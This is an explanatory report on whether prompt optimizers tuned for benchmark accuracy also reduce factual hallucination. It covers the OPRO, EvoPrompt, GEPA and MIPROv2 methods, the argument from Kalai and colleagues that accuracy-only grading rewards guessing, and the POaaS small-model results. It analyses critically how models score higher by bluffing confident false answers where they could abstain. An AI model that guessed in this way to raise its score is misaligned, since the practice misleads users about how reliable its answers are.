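# Whether prompts optimized for benchmark accuracy also reduce factual hallucination

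## How prompts are optimized and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text someone gives it to continue. A prompt usually consists of an instruction that sets out the task and, optionally, worked examples that pair an input with the desired output (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*). A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites the prompt to raise the model's score on a chosen task. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

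Developers mostly use prompt optimizers to raise accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Language models also hallucinate, producing false or unsupported statements in the same fluent style as true ones. If a model answers every question, a prompt that yields more right answers also yields fewer false ones, but this isn't necessarily the case if the model can decline to answer.

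### The optimization loop

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested short instructions with Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It fell to 49.4% with a blend of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." This result would be hard to predict from the wording alone, which is a good reason to search for prompts by trial.

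*A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes published optimizers as following one general loop. An optimizer starts with one or more initial prompts and a development set, which is a small collection of questions with known answers. It scores each prompt by running the model on those questions. Then it generates new prompts (often by asking a language model to write them), scores them, keeps the best and repeats the process. It stops when the scores level off or it reaches its limit on rounds. Researchers then measure the best prompt's performance on a test set that was not used in the search.

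Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, write the goal as a formula. For a single prompt it comes down to this:

best prompt = arg max over p of (1/n) · Σᵢ μ(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here p is a candidate prompt, xᵢ is one of the n questions, yᵢ is its reference answer, and M(p, xᵢ) is the model's output for that prompt and question. The metric μ scores the output against the reference answer, for instance 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. "Arg max" means the p that gives the highest average score. With a metric of 1s and 0s, that average is the accuracy on the development set. Optimizers can't try every possible string of words, so they only approximate the maximum.

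The formula includes only what μ measures. A confident falsehood and "I don't know" can both score 0, and the sum treats them the same. Metrics for maths problems often check only the final number, so a false statement in the explanation above it does not lower the score. An exact-match metric also gives 0 to a true answer in the wrong format. A prompt can therefore raise accuracy by fixing the format while the model makes the same factual claims as before.

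μ can be any scoring function, so a developer could choose one that subtracts points for false answers. But Ramnath and colleagues describe accuracy as the most widespread source of feedback, and Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *POaaS* that most work on optimizers focuses on task accuracy rather than hallucination.

The scores are also imprecise. Yang and colleagues scored candidate prompts on 3.5% of the GSM8K training set, about 260 problems. At an accuracy near 70%, a sample of that size has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so some winning prompts will lead partly by chance.

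### How the main optimizers write new prompts

Yang and colleagues' method, OPRO, prompts a language model with a list of earlier instructions, sorted from lowest to highest score, and a few sample problems. The model then writes new instructions intended to score as high as possible. Each round produces eight instructions, and only the best 20 so far stay on the list.

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that borrows from evolutionary algorithms. A language model combines two parent prompts into a new one and then alters some of the wording. Another version alters only the passages where two prompts differ, on the theory that the shared passages are probably helping. The prompts that score best on the development set are kept for the next round.

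OPRO and EvoPrompt revise prompts mainly using scores, whereas *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses written criticism. A language model comments on the answers and explains how the prompt should change, and another model call rewrites the prompt accordingly. When the researchers optimized prompts for reasoning tasks, they accepted a rewritten prompt only if it did better on a validation set, which is a separate batch of questions set aside for this check.

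*PromptWizard* (Agarwal, Magazine and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rewrite the instruction in several "thinking styles", scores the versions on batches of five training questions, and then asks the model to critique and revise the best one. It also writes new worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and adds an expert persona. One step removes prompt examples whose reasoning is incorrect or hallucinated, but it does not check the answers the model gives later.

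In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) give a language model the complete trace of a few attempts, including the reasoning and any written feedback from the grader, and ask it to revise the prompt. A revision that scores better on that small batch joins a pool. For its next revision, GEPA picks at random among prompts that hold the top score on at least one development question, so the search does not get stuck refining a single prompt. The "Pareto" in its full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to this comparison across questions, not to a trade-off between accuracy and a second goal such as truthfulness.

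MIPROv2, the second version of an optimizer by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, tunes instructions and worked examples together. According to the documentation of DSPy, the software framework that includes it, MIPROv2 first runs the model on training questions and keeps correct attempts as possible examples. A language model then drafts instructions from a summary of the data and the task. Finally, Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses past trials to choose what to test next, searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. When the metric is accuracy, an attempt that ends in "I don't know" scores 0, so this procedure never keeps one as an example for the model to imitate.

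GEPA also runs in DSPy, and a programming book from Manning covers both. The developer supplies a program, a metric and a few training inputs, sometimes only five or ten. By DSPy's estimate, a typical simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes. To optimize for something other than accuracy, the developer only has to write a different metric.

Written feedback gives TextGrad and GEPA a way to respond to false statements that don't affect the score. A critic might point out that an answer contained an invented date, and the next prompt might warn against inventing dates. But the new prompt still has to beat the old one on the metric. The warning will survive if it improves accuracy or comes with another change that does.

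### Three things called hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition covers several kinds of failure, and a prompt that helps with one may not help with the others.

The most familiar kind of hallucination is a false claim from memory. For example, a model asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia might answer Jeddah. The correct answer is Riyadh, which anyone can check in a reference work.

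A model can also make claims that a supplied text does not support. In one of Alansari and Luqman's examples, the text says that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. When asked what the harms are, the model answers that plastic pollution disrupts recycling efforts in cities. Researchers call agreement with the supplied text faithfulness, which is different from truth. Alansari and Luqman point out that unsupported claims are often accurate. A faithful summary can also be false, because it repeats any mistakes in the original article.

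Some questions have no answer. For example, a model asked who was the first person to travel to Mars replies "Sarah Collins in 2022". Alansari and Luqman classify this as a factual error, as they do naming the wrong capital, but the difference matters for measurement. Nobody has travelled to Mars, so no name could be correct, and the model should decline or point out the false premise. On a set of such questions, every answer that names someone is a hallucination. A benchmark with only answerable questions cannot measure how often this happens.

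Alansari and Luqman also count failures of logic as hallucinations, such as giving 50 as the result of 5+5×5. This matters because much of the research on prompt optimizers relies on maths and logic benchmarks. A prompt that gets a model to check its arithmetic may well raise accuracy on GSM8K, but it is much less clear why it would help the model name the capital of Saudi Arabia correctly.

### Four rates from three outcomes

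Consider factual questions that do have known answers. Each response is correct, false or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer. If c, f and a are the shares of the three outcomes, then c + f + a = 100%. Four rates follow from them:

- Accuracy is c. An abstention counts as not correct.
- The hallucination rate is f, the share of all questions that receive a false answer.
- Coverage is c + f, the share of questions that the model answers at all.
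- The false-answer rate is f / (c + f), the share of the answers actually given that are false.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They compare an initial prompt with three possible results of optimizing it.

| Prompt | Correct (accuracy) | False (hallucination rate) | Abstained | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 28.6% |
| A | 60% | 12% | 28% | 72% | 16.7% |
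| B | 60% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 36.8% |
| C | 60% | 23% | 17% | 83% | 27.7% |

An optimizer that scores accuracy would rate the three new prompts equally, since each gains ten points, but the prompts affect false answers differently. Under prompt A, the model gives fewer false answers than before. Under prompt B, it almost stops abstaining, which raises accuracy because a guess is sometimes right and an abstention never counts as right, but also adds a large number of new errors. Under prompt C, false answers rise from 20% to 23% of all questions, yet any given answer is slightly more likely to be true. Whether C is an improvement therefore depends on whether false answers are measured as a share of all questions or only of those the model answers. The table does not show whether the model abstains on the right questions, which needs separate metrics.

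Rearranging the sum gives f = 100% − c − a, so when accuracy rises, the hallucination rate falls only if the abstention rate drops by fewer points than accuracy gained. Prompt B gained 10 points of accuracy and lost 25 points of abstention, so its hallucination rate rose by 15 points. If the model never abstains under either prompt, each point of accuracy gained lowers the hallucination rate by one point. If the model can abstain, accuracy sets only an upper limit on the hallucination rate, which at 60% accuracy can be anything from 0 to 40%.

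Real results leave the same gap. DSPy's documentation describes an informal run in which optimization raised an agent's exact-match score from 24% to 51% on HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset. The agent searched Wikipedia to find its answers. These scores are consistent with a hallucination rate that fell from 76% to zero or one that rose from zero to 49%, though neither extreme is likely.

### The question, stated precisely

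An optimizer starts from an initial prompt and searches for one that makes a model more accurate, while the model's weights stay fixed. The question is whether the hallucination rate on questions the optimizer did not use is lower, the same or higher with the optimized prompt than with the initial one.

The arithmetic above can be used to tell whether a prompt that raises accuracy also reduces hallucination only when both are measured on the same questions and abstentions are counted. If accuracy is measured on a maths benchmark and hallucination on biography questions, one rate cannot be calculated from the other, even for a model that never abstains. The same is true when hallucination is measured by faithfulness to a supplied text or on questions without answers. All of these cases require an experiment.

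Such an experiment can have several outcomes. In a joint gain, accuracy rises and the hallucination rate falls. In a trade-off, both rise, so that the extra correct answers come with extra false ones, or both fall, as when a more cautious prompt leads the model to abstain more. The hallucination rate may also stay the same, whether or not accuracy changes. Finally, accuracy may fall while the hallucination rate rises. Shim and colleagues found this last result when they ran three well-known optimizers on small models, even though the optimizers are designed to raise accuracy.

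## What theory predicts when only accuracy is scored

When only accuracy is scored, a false answer and "I don't know" both get 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading rewards language models for guessing, just as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers rewards students for filling in every blank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, restates the argument and adds experiments. Both papers are about how developers train and grade models, and neither mentions prompt optimizers. But an optimizer that targets accuracy selects prompts by the same kind of grading, so the argument may apply to it too.

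### Why a guess beats an abstention

The formal version concerns a single question. Let R be the set of plausible responses to it, which the researchers assume is finite, and let A be the responses in R that are abstentions. A binary grader g gives every response a score of 0 or 1. It gives 0 to all abstentions and 1 to at least one other response. The test-taker knows these rules but not which response earns the point, so the analysis represents its beliefs as a probability distribution over possible graders. The expected score of a response r is then the probability that g(r) = 1. Kalai and colleagues observe that, whatever the beliefs are:

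A ∩ arg max over r in R of E[g(r)] = ∅

In words, an abstention is never among the responses with the highest expected score.

The proof starts from the fact that every possible grader gives a 1 to some response. The probability that at least one response scores is therefore 1, so the probabilities Pr[g(r) = 1], summed over all responses, must be at least 1. Since there are finitely many responses, at least one has a positive probability of scoring. Abstentions always score 0, so this response isn't an abstention and has a higher expected score than any abstention.

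The advantage of guessing over abstaining can be tiny. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the day and month, which still gives a higher expected accuracy than abstaining. The result concerns the best available guess, since a response that is certain to be wrong scores the same as an abstention.

The observation also holds for models that search the web or a document collection, since a search can fail to find a clear answer and the model must then guess or abstain. It doesn't hold for questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer, because accuracy then rewards abstention. The Nature paper mentions one benchmark with many such questions, the Bias Benchmark for QA. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Nothing in the text settles this, so the answer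 scored as correct is that it can't be determined.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including tests of science, maths and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model (a language model used as a grader) rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Judge models also sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, which gives bluffing a further advantage.

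In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a method for reducing hallucination with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the model abstained. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while the error rate, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 28% to about 9%. With OpenAI's GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42% and errors from about 44% to about 14%. The other two models showed the same pattern. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the method in all four cases, even though it removed more false answers than correct ones every time.

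### The threshold penalty

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for false answers and stating the scoring rule in the question. The rule uses a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a false answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With this penalty, answering pays exactly when the chance of being right is above t. If p is that chance, the expected score of an answer is:

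p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive when p is greater than t, and otherwise the model does at least as well by abstaining. At t = 0 there is no penalty and the score is ordinary accuracy. A false answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula and the Nature version both give 3.

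The same incentive can be written as a reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a false one 0 and an abstention t, answering again raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t. For example, if abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. The Nature paper uses this version in its main experiments because the researchers find it simpler to understand.

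Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add the advice to announce the penalty and build it into the main benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, argues that a few extra tests of uncertainty won't be enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

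Choosing the threshold t means judging how much harm a false answer would do. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so no single t suits both. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports that Wei Xing argued the proposed fixes may work for systems that manage critical business operations or economic infrastructure, where hallucinations cost far more than checking the model's confidence. The article suggests that they are a poor fit for consumer products, because the checks would raise running costs and the abstentions could alienate users. This objection concerns the remedy and doesn't dispute the observation about guessing, but it is a fair reason why a developer might knowingly optimize for accuracy and accept the false answers.

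A prompt optimizer's metric could penalize false answers without the prompt mentioning the penalty. If the metric returned, say, 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a false answer, the search would favour wording that led the model to abstain at the right times. The grader would have to distinguish abstentions from false answers, which SimpleQA's grader does but an exact-match metric doesn't. Telling the model the scoring rule is a separate change, and whether models act on it is a question for experiments on single instructions.

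### From models to prompts

Applying the argument to prompt search is an inference. Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimize scores through their choice of data, architectures and algorithms, and one could add prompts to that list. But their observation describes a test-taker that knows the grading rule and picks its response accordingly. In prompt search, the model that answers the questions usually is not given the metric. The optimizer applies the metric afterwards to decide which prompts to keep.

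Suppose two prompts lead to identical responses except on a few questions, where the model abstains under one prompt and guesses under the other. On any development set, the guessing prompt scores at least as high as the abstaining one, and it scores higher if any guess is right. This is because accuracy scores an abstention as 0, the same as a wrong answer, and it holds whatever the model believes or knows about the grading. However, a search may never produce two prompts that differ in this way, and two real prompts will nearly always differ in other ways too.

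There is good evidence that wording alone can raise both accuracy and hallucination in some models. On SimpleQA without extra instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. Kalai and colleagues then added a scoring rule that told it always to give its best guess. Accuracy rose to 21.8%, errors rose to 76.7% and abstentions fell to 1.5%. An optimizer that measured only accuracy would score the second prompt nearly six points higher, although the hallucination rate more than tripled. But the researchers wrote this instruction themselves, so the result doesn't show that an optimizer would find it.

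### Two routes to higher accuracy

A new prompt can raise accuracy by turning false answers into correct ones, for example by getting the model to work through a problem in steps or read the question more carefully. It can also raise accuracy by turning abstentions into guesses, some of which will be right.

Let x be the share of all questions on which false answers become correct, minus any that go the other way. Let y be the share on which abstentions become answers, and let p be the proportion of those new answers that are correct. Then:

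change in accuracy = x + p·y

change in hallucination rate = −x + (1 − p)·y

When only accuracy is scored, a point gained by correcting wrong answers (x) counts the same as a point gained by answering questions the model previously declined (p·y, where y is the share of questions newly answered and p is the fraction of those answers that are correct). If y is zero, any gain in accuracy also lowers the hallucination rate. If x is zero, a gain in accuracy raises the hallucination rate unless every new answer is correct. If both are positive, the hallucination rate falls only if x is larger than (1 − p)·y.

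The trade-off gets worse as p falls. If the new answers are right 95% of the time, users get 19 correct answers for each false one, and most would be glad of them. At 5%, the ratio is reversed. GPT-5-mini was close to the second case. When told to guess, it answered an additional 61.7% of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy. Assuming that its performance on the questions it had already been answering didn't change, about 9% of the additional answers were correct, which is almost ten new false answers for each new correct one.

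### A worked example with 100 questions

This invented example combines both routes in one search. A model is asked 100 factual questions. It knows the answers to 40. Another 30 are harder, and it gets 40% of those right if it answers them. The last 30 are obscure, and it gets only 5% of those right if it answers them.

An optimizer compares four prompts:

- Under the cautious prompt, the model answers only the 40 questions it knows.
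- Under the answer-everything prompt, it answers all 100 at the success rates just given.
- Under the improved prompt, its success rate on the 30 harder questions rises from 40% to 70%, and it abstains on the obscure ones.
- Under the improved prompt with guessing, it has the same 70% success rate on the harder questions but also answers the obscure ones.

The table gives the expected results. In the last column, each correct answer earns 1 point and each false answer loses 3 points, the penalty for t = 0.75.

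| Prompt | Correct | False | Abstained | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Answer everything | 53.5 | 46.5 | 0 | −86 |
| Improved | 61 | 9 | 30 | 34 |
| Improved with guessing | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | −50 |

The improved prompt with guessing has the highest accuracy, 62.5%, so it is selected when only accuracy is scored. Per 100 questions, it gives 1.5 more correct answers than the improved prompt that abstains, and 28.5 more false ones. Most of its correct answers come from real knowledge, but guesses account for about three quarters of its false answers.

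At t = 0.75, that prompt falls to −50 and the cautious prompt scores highest, with 40 points. It beats the improved prompt, which gets 21 more questions right, because the improved prompt's answers to the harder questions have a 70% chance of being correct, below the 75% threshold. Each of these answers has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the 30 of them lose 6 points. At t = 0.5, where a false answer loses only 1 point, the improved prompt would score 52 points to the cautious prompt's 40. A developer who picks a stricter threshold than the application needs will therefore lose useful answers.

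A very small penalty is enough to remove the worst guesses, so even a roughly chosen one would work better here than none. The improved prompt scores higher than its guessing version once a false answer loses more than about 0.05 points. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 5%, which is the success rate on the obscure questions.

Whether the same winning prompt improves both accuracy and the hallucination rate depends on the initial prompt. If the optimizer started from the answer-everything prompt, accuracy rose by nine points and the hallucination rate fell by nine. If it started from the cautious prompt, accuracy rose by 22.5 points and the hallucination rate rose by 37.5. A study that reports only the final prompt's hallucination rate, or uses an initial prompt unlike the one a developer would start with, could be misleading.

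Compared with the cautious prompt, even the improved prompt without guessing is a trade-off, because it gives 21 more correct answers but raises false answers from 0 to 9. Many developers would accept that, so a higher hallucination rate doesn't always make a prompt worse to use.

### What limits the prediction

The example assumes that a better prompt can raise the success rate on the harder questions from 40% to 70%. This is possible only if the model already has much of the relevant knowledge and the initial prompt fails to bring it out. A prompt adds no knowledge unless a person or the optimizer writes facts into it. Those facts can help with the questions they concern, but not with unrelated questions, such as the birthday of someone the prompt doesn't mention.

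Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect gaps of this kind in every model. They analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and how often a model hallucinates on them after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. They show that this rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the statistics of their training text, and later training can teach a model to abstain instead. But neither that training nor a new prompt supplies the missing date, so on such questions an optimizer can only change whether the model guesses.

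*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable regardless of architecture, training or prompt engineering. Its central proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the "correct" answers so that each model is wrong on at least one input. This rules out a model that is right about everything, but because the correct answers are defined only to contradict the models, the proof reveals little about how often a model will be wrong on ordinary questions. It also doesn't treat abstention as a way to avoid error. Kalai and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Their co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk on the paper that later training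 could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. For prompt search, both papers imply that no wording will make a model correct on every question, so a prompt can't eliminate hallucination unless it gets the model to abstain on some questions.

Models seem to have some of the information they would need to abstain well. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. It measured the difference between a model's strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, just before the model produced its first word. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from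 11% for one model to 41% for another. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* concludes that these hallucinations are a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

If that is right, a prompt could reduce false answers without adding any facts, by making the model more likely to abstain when the signal is there. It could just as well make the model less likely to abstain, and scoring only accuracy favours that change on questions that have answers. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test prompt optimizers. Instructions to be careful don't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

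The search may also never find a prompt that suppresses abstention. The language model that writes the new prompts is likely to propose "Work through the problem step by step", but it may not propose "never say you don't know", particularly if the traces it is given contain few abstentions. MIPROv2 could suppress abstention without any such instruction, because the worked examples it collects never include an abstention. One preregistered experiment has tested whether abstention falls in practice.

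Even when the pool contains both kinds of prompt, chance may determine which scores higher. In the example, the improved prompt, which abstains, scores only 1.5 questions in 100 below its guessing version. If the model's answers to the harder questions vary independently from one run to the next, the abstaining prompt will score higher in roughly three comparisons out of ten. Accuracy scoring favors guessing more strongly when guesses succeed more often, as on multiple-choice tests with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time. It favors guessing only weakly on obscure open questions, but each point gained by guessing there adds the most false answers.

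Finally, if a model already answers almost every question, an optimizer can raise its accuracy substantially only by replacing false answers with correct ones. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on only 2.6% of SimpleQA questions before Kalai and colleagues told it to guess and on 0.4% afterwards. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 20.6% to 20.2%, and its error rate rose from 76.8% to 79.3%.

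## Accuracy and factuality measured side by side on small models

*POaaS*, a paper Shim and colleagues presented at a fact verification workshop in March 2026, reports one of the few experiments to measure accuracy and hallucination together. They tested three well-known optimizers, EvoPrompt, OPRO and PromptWizard, on two small language models against a baseline with no optimization. All three lowered both accuracy and factuality (the share of responses without a hallucination). Shim and colleagues' own method raised both, but it works quite differently from a prompt optimizer.

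### How the comparison worked

Shim and colleagues studied models small enough to run on a phone or in a browser, using Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 3 and 8 billion parameters. Developers often have a large model write prompts for a smaller one, but in this study each model wrote the candidate prompts, criticized them and answered the questions itself, as it would have to on a device with no access to a larger model.

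Three of the tests measure accuracy: GSM8K; BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks; and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option multiple-choice questions. A program extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the reference answer. The unoptimized prompts were already fairly good. They included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning for BBH and eight for GSM8K.

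The other three tests, HaluEval, HalluLens and FActScore, are datasets for studying hallucination. Shim and colleagues used their questions but replaced the original scoring with a single judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 received each response with any reference text and labelled the response "hallucinated" if it introduced unsupported or contradicted facts. The factuality score is the share of responses without that label, so subtracting it from 100% gives the hallucination rate. "I don't know" introduces no facts, so it should count as factual.

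Each test used the same 500 items for every method. Each cell in the table gives the 3B model's percentage first, then the 8B model's, and higher is better.

| Method | BBH | GSM8K | Common-senseQA | Average accuracy | HaluEval | HalluLens | FActScore | Average factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 42.2 / 51.8 | 77.2 / 82.4 | 71.6 / 76.2 | 63.7 / 70.1 | 68.2 / 74.6 | 48.8 / 56.2 | 16.6 / 24.8 | 44.5 / 51.9 |
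| EvoPrompt | 35.8 / 44.2 | 75.4 / 80.6 | 68.2 / 73.4 | 59.8 / 66.1 | 67.6 / 74.0 | 46.8 / 54.2 | 16.4 / 24.4 | 43.6 / 50.9 |
| OPRO | 32.4 / 40.6 | 74.2 / 79.2 | 65.8 / 70.8 | 57.5 / 63.5 | 66.8 / 73.0 | 45.6 / 52.8 | 15.8 / 23.6 | 42.7 / 49.8 |
| PromptWizard | 10.4 / 18.6 | 72.4 / 77.8 | 63.6 / 68.2 | 48.8 / 54.9 | 65.2 / 71.4 | 43.8 / 50.2 | 14.8 / 22.6 | 41.3 / 48.1 |
| POaaS | 46.0 / 54.0 | 79.0 / 83.2 | 73.0 / 77.2 | 66.0 / 71.5 | 70.2 / 76.0 | 52.0 / 57.6 | 22.0 / 26.2 | 48.1 / 53.3 |

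PromptWizard lowered scores the most. On the 3B model, BBH accuracy fell from 42.2% to 10.4% and average factuality from 44.5% to 41.3%. EvoPrompt also lowered every score, but by the least.

Accuracy and factuality both got worse, so this result can't confirm or refute the prediction about guessing, which concerns prompts that raise accuracy. The study does show that running an accuracy optimizer doesn't guarantee an improvement in either measure.

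The accuracy and factuality scores in the table may come from different prompts. Shim and colleagues write that each optimizer produced one prompt per benchmark, so the prompt behind a BBH score would differ from the one behind a HaluEval score. They also don't say what metric the optimizers used on the factuality datasets. Testing for a tradeoff between accuracy and hallucination would require running the same prompt on both kinds of benchmark.

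### Which differences exceed sampling error

With 500 items, some of these differences could be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the scores of two methods on separate samples of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500 )

For scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points, so a difference must exceed about 6.2 points to fall outside the usual 95% margin. For scores near 16%, such as those on FActScore, the threshold is about 4.6 points.

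By this standard, nine of the 18 accuracy differences are real, and all nine are losses. All three optimizers lose accuracy on BBH with both models, PromptWizard loses accuracy on CommonsenseQA with both models, and OPRO's loss on CommonsenseQA with the 3B model narrowly meets the standard. None of the 18 factuality differences meets it. The largest factuality loss, PromptWizard's six points on HalluLens with the 8B model, falls just short.

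Averaging the three tests in each half of the table reduces the noise. All three optimizers' losses in average accuracy then exceed the margin of error. On factuality, where the margin is about 3.2 points, only PromptWizard's losses exceed it, at 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.8 for the 8B model. EvoPrompt lost about one point of factuality and OPRO about two, both well within the margin.

This test is stricter than necessary. Every method was tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison could use only the items whose verdict changed. PromptWizard's five-point loss on HalluLens with the 3B model is a net loss of 25 items, which would be statistically significant if fewer than about 160 of the 500 verdicts changed. Shim and colleagues don't report how many did. Even a paired analysis couldn't make the smallest losses significant, such as EvoPrompt's loss of a single biography on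 FActScore with the 3B model.

In all six factuality comparisons (three datasets on each of two models), the unoptimized prompt scored higher than the prompts from all three optimizers. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference. If the optimizers had no effect, the chance of this result would be roughly 1 in 4,000.

The results are more regular than one would expect. The five methods finish in the same order on all six tests with both models, even where adjacent methods are only one to four items apart and chance should sometimes have swapped them. EvoPrompt lost the same number of items with the 3B model as with the 8B model on each of GSM8K, HaluEval and HalluLens. POaaS gained seven items on each factuality dataset with the 8B model. This regularity is possible, but it is a reason to want a replication before relying on differences of a point or two.

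### Why the optimizers may have failed

PromptWizard's BBH scores are too low to reflect poor reasoning alone. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, point out that eight of BBH's 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five options. Random guessing would therefore score at least 22%, even with no credit on the other ten tasks. PromptWizard scored 10.4% with the 3B model and 18.6% with the 8B model. The most likely explanation is that many responses contained no answer the grading program could extract.

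Small models often fail to give answers in an extractable form on such tasks. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports that answer extraction failed for 42.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the harder successor to BBH. If the same happened with PromptWizard, most of its 32-point loss comes from the format of the answers and has little to do with how many false claims the model makes. This would fit its much smaller loss on the factuality datasets, where GPT-5 read the whole response and no particular format was required.

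Using a single prompt for all of BBH may have contributed to the losses there. The unoptimized version used different worked examples for each of the 23 tasks, which range from judging true-or-false expressions to sorting words. An instruction or example that suits one task can easily lead the model to use the wrong answer format on another. Losses were under five points on GSM8K, which has only one kind of problem and one kind of answer.

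Shim and colleagues put much of the blame on long, structured prompts. At inference, OPRO's prompts added an average of 2,840 tokens to the input, PromptWizard's 3,520 and EvoPrompt's 4,180. *EffGen* (2026) also reports that small models get systematically worse once prompts pass certain thresholds of complexity, and its method compresses typical prompts to 20–30% of their length. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues warn that instruction-heavy prompts written by advanced models can overwhelm lightweight ones.

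But length can't be the whole explanation, because EvoPrompt added the most tokens and did the least harm. OPRO's figure is also surprising, since OPRO usually produces an instruction of a sentence or two. Shim and colleagues print their question templates but not the optimized prompts, so readers can't see what those thousands of tokens were.

The 512-token output cap may also have affected the results. It was the same for every method, but a prompt that asks for elaborate reasoning makes the model more likely to run out of tokens before it states its answer, which counts as an error on a maths problem. A biography that stops early contains fewer claims and so has fewer chances to be wrong. The cap could therefore reduce accuracy while leaving factuality unchanged or even raising it.

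Another likely cause is that the models were poor optimizers. In *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024), models of various sizes optimized their own instructions for GSM8K. With Google's Gemini-Pro, OPRO reached 76.9%, against 71.3% for "Let's think step by step". OPRO did worse than that prompt with Mistral 7B (32.1% against 37.5%) and Llama-2-70B (28.0% against 39.4%), though the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, improved from 24.3% to 29.8%. One instruction OPRO produced with Llama-2-13B, "Congratulations! You're a math genius!", scored 17.6%.

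Zhang and colleagues ran OPRO for 100 rounds with eight new instructions in each. Shim and colleagues ran it for ten rounds with 130 model calls in total, including those for scoring. They used 172 calls for 20 generations of EvoPrompt and 96 calls for ten iterations of PromptWizard. If one call answers one question, their OPRO runs could score prompts on at most 12 questions per round, compared with about 260 per candidate in the original OPRO experiments. An accuracy measured on 12 questions has a standard error of about 14 points, so searches this small select prompts largely by luck.

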